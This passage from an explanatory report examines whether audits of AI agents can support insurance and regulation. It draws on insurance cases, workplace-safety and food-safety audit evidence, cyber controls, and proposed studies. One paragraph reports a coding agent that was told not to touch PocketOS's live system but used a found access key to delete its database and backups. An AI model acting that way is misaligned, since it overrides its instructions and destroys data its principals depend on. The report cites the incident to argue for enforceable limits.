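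Criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, an insurance broker's account, reports that Travelers said its investigation found ICS had used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. In August, ICS agreed, and the two companies asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", according to Insurance Journal (2022). ICS received no cover for any past, present or future claim.

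Because ICS agreed, no judge had to decide whether the statement was false or how much it mattered. As far as the allegations show, nobody had audited the control. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a wrong audit report, but it shows what a policyholder can lose.

Lockton explains that an American insurer can generally cancel a policy over a false statement if the truth would have changed its decision to accept the risk. This applies even if the policyholder did not intend to deceive and the statement is unrelated to the loss being claimed. Suppose the retailer writes on its application that an employee approves every refund above $100, but the phone line has no approval step. If a fraudster then defrauds the retailer through its website chat, the insurer might still try to cancel the whole policy because of the phone line.

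An audit would reduce this danger only if it tested the statements in the application. At ICS, an auditor who examined only the firewall could have written an accurate, clean report without testing the disputed answer. The retailer should give its auditor the application form, ask it to test each answer about a control, and pass any exceptions on to the insurer. An insurer that read about the March outage and sold the policy anyway would find it hard to argue later that the retailer had hidden the outage.

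### The records a claim needs

After a loss, the retailer usually has to show that the policy covers what happened, and the insurer has to show that any exclusion applies. Both need to know what the agent did and why. Leung and colleagues' *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists seven kinds of records for this purpose.

| Record | In the refund example | What a claims adjuster can learn |
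| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and rules | The agent's instructions and the refund policy on the day | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Inputs and context | The customer's messages and the documents the agent looked up | Whether someone manipulated it |
| Model and supplier | The model's name, version and settings | Whether an update may have caused the fault |
| Tools and identities | The agent's calls to the payment software, and the account it used | Whether it had more authority than it needed |
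| Human decisions | Approvals, refusals and overrides | Whether an employee really approved the refund |
| Output and action | The agent's reply and the payment | What the agent did |
| Loss and claim | Bank records, recovered sums and the date the retailer told its insurer | How much the insurer owes |

The records must also be linked. Logs of payments and conversations are of little use if nobody can tell which conversation led to which payment.

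A company can have good records of what an AI agent did and still lack a control that would have stopped it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car-rental firms, in nine seconds, according to its founder. The agent had instructions not to touch the live system, but it found an access key that let it make changes there. Leung and colleagues judge that the public evidence is good enough to reconstruct most of the incident, but that the company had no enforceable limit on the agent, because the instructions couldn't stop it from using the key. An underwriter who had seen an audit of the agent's permissions could have learned that this limit was missing before selling a policy.

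In the Air Canada case, the customer kept a record of the chatbot's answer, but the published decision does not show that the airline produced its own records. Without records of the model version, instructions and documents the chatbot used, an airline would struggle to show an insurer why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada had to pay only about 812 Canadian dollars, but missing records could also defeat an insurance claim for millions.

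An auditor can test the retailer's records before a claim depends on them, for example by picking a refund from three months ago and asking for all seven kinds of records. If the model version is missing, the retailer can change its logging or ask the developer for the information. Leung and colleagues also warn that companies have an incentive to keep only the records that favour them, which is another reason for independent checks. Their framework is still untested on actual insurance claims, so insurers don't yet know which of the seven kinds will matter most.

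### Why a true audit may not make a risk insurable

Even if an audit is completely accurate and the retailer keeps to every condition, an insurer may still be unable to sell a policy at a price the retailer would pay.

One obstacle is the amount of loss data insurers need. In the pricing example, the insurer was told how often safer and riskier companies pass the audit and how often they have claims. Actual insurers have to learn this from experience. If the audit works as assumed, 100 certified companies would produce four or five claims a year. If it were worthless, they would produce six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 certified companies, the insurer would expect about 45 claims instead of 60. Chance would often move either number by about seven, so the difference would be barely detectable after a full year.

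By then, many of the companies would have replaced their agents. Trout and colleagues add that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. The regular tests they recommend can make up for the missing data on frequent, minor errors, but they work less well for rare, expensive failures, which account for much of what a large policy has to cover.

Accumulation risk is the hardest obstacle. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of the foundation models that businesses use, so one fault could cause losses at thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified companies and expects to pay an average of $44,600 per company in an ordinary year. With a 10 percent margin, it collects about $50 million in premiums. One year in 50, a fault in a shared model leads 300 of the companies to claim $1 million each. The insurer then owes $300 million,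 even though all 1,000 audit reports were accurate.

Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows this with a formula. If a shared fault occurs with probability *q* each year, then as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a bad year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

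In the example, that variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × ($300,000 − $44,600)², which gives a standard deviation of about $36,000 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. The standard deviation from ordinary bad luck falls from about $6,500 with 1,000 policies to about $650 with 100,000.

Auditors can help an insurer measure this exposure. They can record which model each policyholder uses, so the insurer can count how many depend on the same one. They can also check whether limits outside the model, such as the retailer's $500 cap, would hold if the model failed. Some companies arrange for another developer's model to take over in an emergency, and an auditor can switch off the main model to see whether this works.

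Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now, including its invented facts. This would protect the insurer but remove coverage that many buyers want. Leung and colleagues found eight products advertised as covering invented facts. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. If the retailer's agent made up a refund rule, an adjuster would have to establish whether the model or the retailer's own instructions caused it. The adjuster might send the same question to the model without those instructions to see whether it made up the rule again. This test requires complete records, and for a $300 refund it would cost more than the claim.

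Investors could take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose them money if a specified disaster occurs. Leung and colleagues explain that there is no agreed, measurable event that would trigger such a bond for AI. A developer's model might go offline for six hours and cause few losses, or stay online and give bad answers that cause very large ones. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to help a stronger market develop. American nuclear power offers a precedent. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the plants' owners jointly cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest.

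Trout and colleagues suggest that developers of frontier models insure one another against catastrophes caused by those models, through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want strict audits of the others. Because the developers are also competitors, the mutual would need auditors who could see each member's secrets without passing them on.

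## Whether a good audit result means responsible management and fewer losses

Insurers that give certified companies a discount and regulators that inspect them less often both rely on the fifth premise, that companies which meet an auditor's criteria have responsible managers and will probably cause less harm. AI audits are so new that the best evidence about this premise comes from factories, food producers and computer networks.

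### Three meanings of responsible management

Calling a company responsible can mean that it follows the rules, that it works hard to find and handle risks, or that it is unlikely to cause harm. The retailer could have any one of these qualities without the other two.

| Meaning | At the retailer | How an auditor can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity | An employee approves every refund above $100, as the policy requires | Compare the records with the policy |
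| Diligence | A manager notices that some customers get several $90 refunds in a day, and has the software changed | Look for problems that the company found by itself, and for what it did next |
| Low risk | The agent will probably lose the retailer less than $10,000 next year | Infer it from tests, limits and past losses |

Audits most directly show whether a company meets a standard. Some standards also require signs of diligence, such as regular incident reviews, but a company can hold these reviews and ignore the findings.

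A regulator needs to know whether a company followed the rules, because it can usually fine a company only for breaking one. To decide which companies to leave alone, it also needs evidence of diligence, since no legislature can write a rule for every hazard and a diligent company may notice hazards the rules miss. An insurer needs low risk, because it loses money when a company's claims exceed its premiums, even if the company is compliant and diligent. A poorly managed company can still be profitable to insure if its AI agent can't spend more than $20. Diligence matters to the insurer mostly because the risk may change before the policy ends.

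A diligent company can still suffer a terrible loss. In 2008, *Listeria* bacteria in deli meat from the Canadian company Maple Leaf Foods caused 57 illnesses and 22 deaths. Powell, Erdozain and colleagues report in *Audits and inspections are never enough* (2013) that the plant had satisfactory marks from federal inspectors, trained its staff and ran over 3,000 environmental tests a year, more than the rules required. The bacteria probably came from meat residue deep inside slicing machines that staff had cleaned as the manufacturer instructed.

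Some of those tests had detected *Listeria* in the plant in the months before the outbreak, but Maple Leaf failed to recognise the pattern. An independent review also found that senior managers had not focused enough on food safety. An auditor who counted the tests would have been impressed, so the retailer's auditor would learn more by asking what the staff did about last month's alerts.

A careless company can go for years without a loss. In the pricing example, the riskier companies had a 10 percent chance of a claim each year and the safer ones had a 2 percent chance. Over five years, 59 percent of the riskier companies and 90 percent of the safer ones would have no claims. If half of all companies are safer, a clean five-year record raises the chance that a given company is safer from 50 percent to about 60 percent. Passing the audit raised it to 69 percent. When losses are rare, even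 a mediocre audit can be more informative than a clean claims history, as long as the audit works as well as the insurer assumes.

A company can also meet nearly every criterion of a poor standard. In July 2011, the cantaloupe grower Jensen Farms scored 96 percent in an audit, according to a congressional report summarised by Food Engineering. Its melons caused a *Listeria* outbreak that summer. The auditor had noted on the front page that the farm did not use an antimicrobial wash, but this hardly affected the score. Powell and colleagues suggest that industry standards may have been too weak on *Listeria* because earlier research had focused on *Salmonella*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the audits allowed the farm and its buyers to ignore federal safety guidelines. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by noting that the refund agent can pay $90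 five times but still giving the retailer 96 percent.

### Workplace inspections and safety certificates

If certified companies have fewer accidents, the reason may be that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates (a selection effect) or that audits make companies more careful (a causal effect). An insurer can use certificates to set this year's prices in either case. A legislature that wants to require audits needs the effect to be causal, because a certificate that every company must have no longer identifies the careful ones.

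Telling the two apart is hard. Officials often inspect a workplace because it has had accidents, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could make inspections seem to cause accidents. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences can produce "highly inaccurate results".

California's safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random, which largely removes this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove firms out of business. Both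 estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 16 percent for injury rates and about 8 to 40 percent for costs. These intervals are converted from the logarithms in which the paper appears to give them.

The study was not a full randomised trial. Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the agency drew its sample, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the research, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. They built the comparison group themselves, so it may have included firms that the agency selected but never visited. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

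Officials with legal powers carried out these inspections, and the employers had not asked for them. The result is good evidence that outside scrutiny can prevent harm when the law backs it, but weaker evidence that an auditor hired by the company can do the same. The Gujarat experiment, in which factories polluted less once their private auditors became more honest, is closer to that case, though those auditors also had a regulator's backing.

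Evidence on voluntary certificates is more mixed. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study ISO 9001, the quality-management counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

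Selection could explain much of the growth. A company close to failure is unlikely to pay for a certificate, and one that expects to win large customers may need one. Researchers can match companies on size and industry, but not on their owners' private expectations. The injury figures are more relevant to an insurer. An insurer that gave ISO 9001 companies a discount on injury cover would not have recovered the discount through lower costs. A certificate may indicate that a company is well run, but not that it will have fewer of the losses an insurer covers.

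OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, is a fairer test because it is meant to prevent the harm being measured. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury data. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and estimated that certification reduced the number of cases by a further 20 percent.

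*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the certified workplaces already had a 14 percent lower risk of severe accidents than the others. At the three-year follow-up, their risk was 15 percent lower, so the difference had barely changed.

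The two studies may have reached different results partly because of when they started counting accidents. A company may fix its worst hazards while preparing for the audit, and a study that starts counting shortly before certification would miss that improvement, a possibility Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge. The studies also measured different kinds of accidents. Both found that certified workplaces were safer than average, which is enough to justify a modest discount from an insurer. But they disagree about whether certification itself prevents accidents, so a legislature has less reason to expect that making it compulsory would prevent them.

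### Cyber controls and insurance claims

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI because the controls are similar and insurers already ask about them. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched companies' answers to the insurance broker's security questionnaire with claims and reported incidents between November 2020 and November 2021. For each control, it divided the chance of an incident among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

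The last two columns of the table combine those ratios with the overall incident rate of 9.6 percent, which is assumed to apply to the same companies.

| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it | Chance of an incident with it | Chance without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
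| A target of patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 9% | 16% |

Marsh McLennan highlights secure settings because they have the highest ratio. But nearly every company had them, so a "yes" lowers an insurer's estimate only from 9.6 to about 8 percent. A "yes" on fast patching lowers it to 5 percent, even though the ratio is smaller. A "no" on secure settings is a strong warning, but it is rare, so the evidence for it comes from few companies. If AI certificates became common, lacking one would likewise change an insurer's estimate much more than holding one.

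The study can't show that the controls prevented incidents. Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately, and a company without secure settings probably lacks other protections too. The companies also described their own controls, and nobody audited the answers. In a later Marsh McLennan analysis, companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. But practising what to do after a break-in should not do much to prevent one. The more likely explanation is that these companies are careful in other ways as well.

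The results for multi-factor authentication are a good argument for auditing details. Companies that required it for all remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. The ratio was 0.85 for companies that required it for administrator accounts and 0.84 for those that required it for their most sensitive data, which means they had slightly more incidents than companies that didn't. But companies that required it in all three places had a ratio of 1.44. An insurer that asks only "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" couldn't distinguish these companies from ones like ICS, which allegedly used it only on its firewall. An audit can establish how widely a company uses a control much more reliably than a questionnaire can.

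### Food producers that passed their audits

Critics of audits most often cite disasters at companies that had passed them. In March 2008, an auditor rated a plant of the Peanut Corporation of America "SUPERIOR". Less than a year later, investigators linked the company to a *Salmonella* outbreak that sickened 691 people and killed nine. The company had known when the auditor would arrive, and its own test records showed *Salmonella* in its products as far back as June 2007. The auditor, who specialised in fresh produce, did not know that peanuts could carry the bacteria. State inspectors had found only minor problems.

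Powell and colleagues list several similar cases. A 2025 column in Food Safety Magazine describes more recent outbreaks in which most of the companies had acceptable audit scores, and concludes that the entire system is broken.

An audit can be quite informative even if most outbreaks come from plants that passed it. Powell and colleagues point out that most food companies have some kind of audit, so a company behind an outbreak will probably have had one too. Suppose auditors pass 9,500 of 10,000 plants. Later, 1 percent of the plants that passed cause an outbreak, as do 5 percent of those that failed. The plants that failed are five times as likely to cause an outbreak, yet 95 of the 120 outbreaks, or 79 percent, come from plants that passed.

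The disasters also had different causes. At the peanut plant, the auditor missed the contamination, so the third premise failed. At Jensen Farms, the auditor recorded the missing wash, but the farm still passed under the scoring system, so the fifth premise failed. A more skilled auditor would have helped at the peanut plant, but only better criteria would have helped at Jensen Farms.

To learn whether audits predict outbreaks, researchers would have to compare the scores of companies that caused outbreaks with those of companies that did not. Powell and colleagues knew of no such study of food audits, but they cite one of more than 160,000 government restaurant inspections in Tennessee over seven years. Restaurants linked to outbreaks had scores no different from the rest. This finding is more worrying than a list of disasters because the study included restaurants that had no outbreak.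 Still, the inspections may have prevented outbreaks by making every restaurant cleaner, even if the scores did not show which restaurants were more dangerous.

A ten-year study of American railroads came closest to distinguishing conformity from low risk. High audit scores were partly associated with better legal compliance, but not necessarily with better safety. If the same is true of AI audits, a regulator could still use them to check compliance, but an insurer would be wrong to base its prices on them.

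Powell and colleagues also report that buyers' own audits found problems at the Peanut Corporation of America that the hired auditors had missed. The buyers would have had to recall their own products if the peanuts were contaminated, so they had a reason to look harder.

### Audit-washing and the reply

Audits can also do harm. A falsely reassuring audit wastes money and can displace something that worked. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable without being so. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws.

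An audit can improve a control and still lead to larger losses if managers respond by dropping another check. Suppose the retailer's finance staff recheck refunds every month and recover half of the money that the agent wrongly paid. An audit then leads to changes that cut wrong payments by 20 percent, but the finance director, reassured by the certificate, ends the monthly check. For every $100 that the agent used to pay wrongly, the retailer lost $50 before the audit and now loses $80.

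Detailed checklists can reduce an audit to box-ticking. They make auditors more consistent and cheaper to train but, according to Powell and colleagues, less able to judge risks particular to one company. The firm that rated the peanut plant typically considered more than 300 elements in its audits. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI auditing could likewise turn into a "checkbox exercise".

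*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments, to find what makes an audit lead to consequences. Only some of the audits changed anything. The paper uses "audit" more broadly than accountants do, for any independent assessment meant to hold someone to account, even if the company never agreed to it.

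In the audits that led to change, the auditors usually named a specific system and demanded a specific remedy. They also had legal power, or publicity that reached someone who had it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Journalists had no legal power, but their work helped bring about a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing ads. An audit's goal, target and scope mattered more than whether it took place before or after a product's release.

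Consultancies, whose work is closest to the retailer's audit, had the least visible results. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined the audit's scope. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics said that HireVue had misrepresented the audit's findings.

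Birhane and colleagues may make consultancy audits look less effective than they are. Journalists publish when they have found a scandal, whereas a consultancy's client may fix a fault without disclosing it. The researchers therefore call the effects of most consultancy audits unclear rather than absent. They also counted media coverage as an impact, but an article about a faulty system does not necessarily mean that the system harms fewer people.

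Defenders of audits can reply that even an audit that reaches the wrong overall opinion creates records, sets deadlines and makes particular people accountable for defects. Before the retailer's audit, perhaps nobody in management knew that refunds went through automatically after 24 hours. Afterwards, a dated report describes the fault, and a named manager has 30 days to fix it. If fraudsters exploit it three months later, the manager can't claim not to have known, and the insurer or a harmed customer has a document to cite.

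The reply is sound but incomplete. Jensen Farms shows that an audit record prevents harm only if it reaches someone with both the power and a reason to act. Any buyer could have read the auditor's front-page note about the missing wash before the outbreak, but the note mostly helped investigators afterwards. Powell and colleagues report that buyers often don't read audit reports closely, and that neither the auditor nor the company had to report even a failed audit to the authorities.

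Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that audits could deliver accountability if governments required them and oversaw professional auditors who follow established standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, say that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that external ones need credible standards, which they don't trust the industry to write. The food cases support both demands. Government oversight could have ensured that someone acted on a bad report, and independent standards might have led auditors to treat the missing wash as seriously as it deserved.

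### Outcome data for AI, and a study that could test the link

As of 2026, there is little outcome data on audited AI systems. Some outside audits have led to better products. Birhane and colleagues cite Gender Shades, an audit of commercial facial analysis by academic researchers, as one that meaningfully improved systems in use. The published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 came mostly from employers with good results. Leung and colleagues compared public AI incidents with insurance products, not with audit results. Insurers want to know whether systems that passed an audit later caused fewer losses than similar systems that failed or never had one, which this evidence doesn't show.

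Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with their customers' private data. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system run by the government, like NASA's for aviation safety. Their most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and turned the findings into best practices. They credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths while insurance became easier to get. A shared AI database could do something similar if each entry also recorded whether anyone had audited the system, against which criteria and with what result.

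Random assignment could separate selection from effect, which a database alone would not do. An insurer could offer a free audit to retailers with refund agents, then randomly choose half of the applicants to get it now and have the rest wait a year. Because all of them had wanted an audit, any later difference between the halves would show its effect. Comparing the waiting retailers with those that never applied would show selection. The insurer should save its full list of applicants before the draw, because Levine and colleagues lacked the list from which the agency had drawn its sample.

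Claims are too rare to be a practical outcome for such a study. If an audit cut the share of retailers with a claim each year from 6 to 4.5 percent, the study would need about 7,000 retailers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the audit reduced claims by only 9.4 percent, the size of the effect on injuries in California, the study would need more than 50,000 retailers.

Wrongly paid refunds are a more practical measure. Independent clerks could recheck 200 refunds at each retailer a year later, without knowing which retailers had been audited. If 15 percent of refunds are wrong on average, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points between retailers, about 250 retailers would be enough to detect a fall to 12 percent. The insurer would still have to assume that fewer small errors mean fewer large losses. That is uncertain, because a large loss may come from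 an attack unlike any ordinary refund.

The insurer also needs to know whether the audit result predicts losses. Auditors could examine several hundred agents and keep the results sealed for a year, so that neither the retailers nor the insurer could react to them. They would have to unseal a result early if they found a fault that could seriously hurt someone. After the year, researchers would compare the results with the losses that followed. If losses were no lower among the agents that passed, the insurer should stop giving a discount for passing.

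None of this works for frontier developers as a group, because there are too few of them and the harms that matter most may never have happened before. Researchers could randomise within a company instead. If a developer has 60 safety controls, auditors could examine a random 30 in depth, and a second team could test all 60 six months later. If the audited controls then worked better than the rest, the audit probably improved them. The study would underestimate the benefit if staff tightened all 60 when the auditors arrived. It also could not show whether better controls would prevent a catastrophe.
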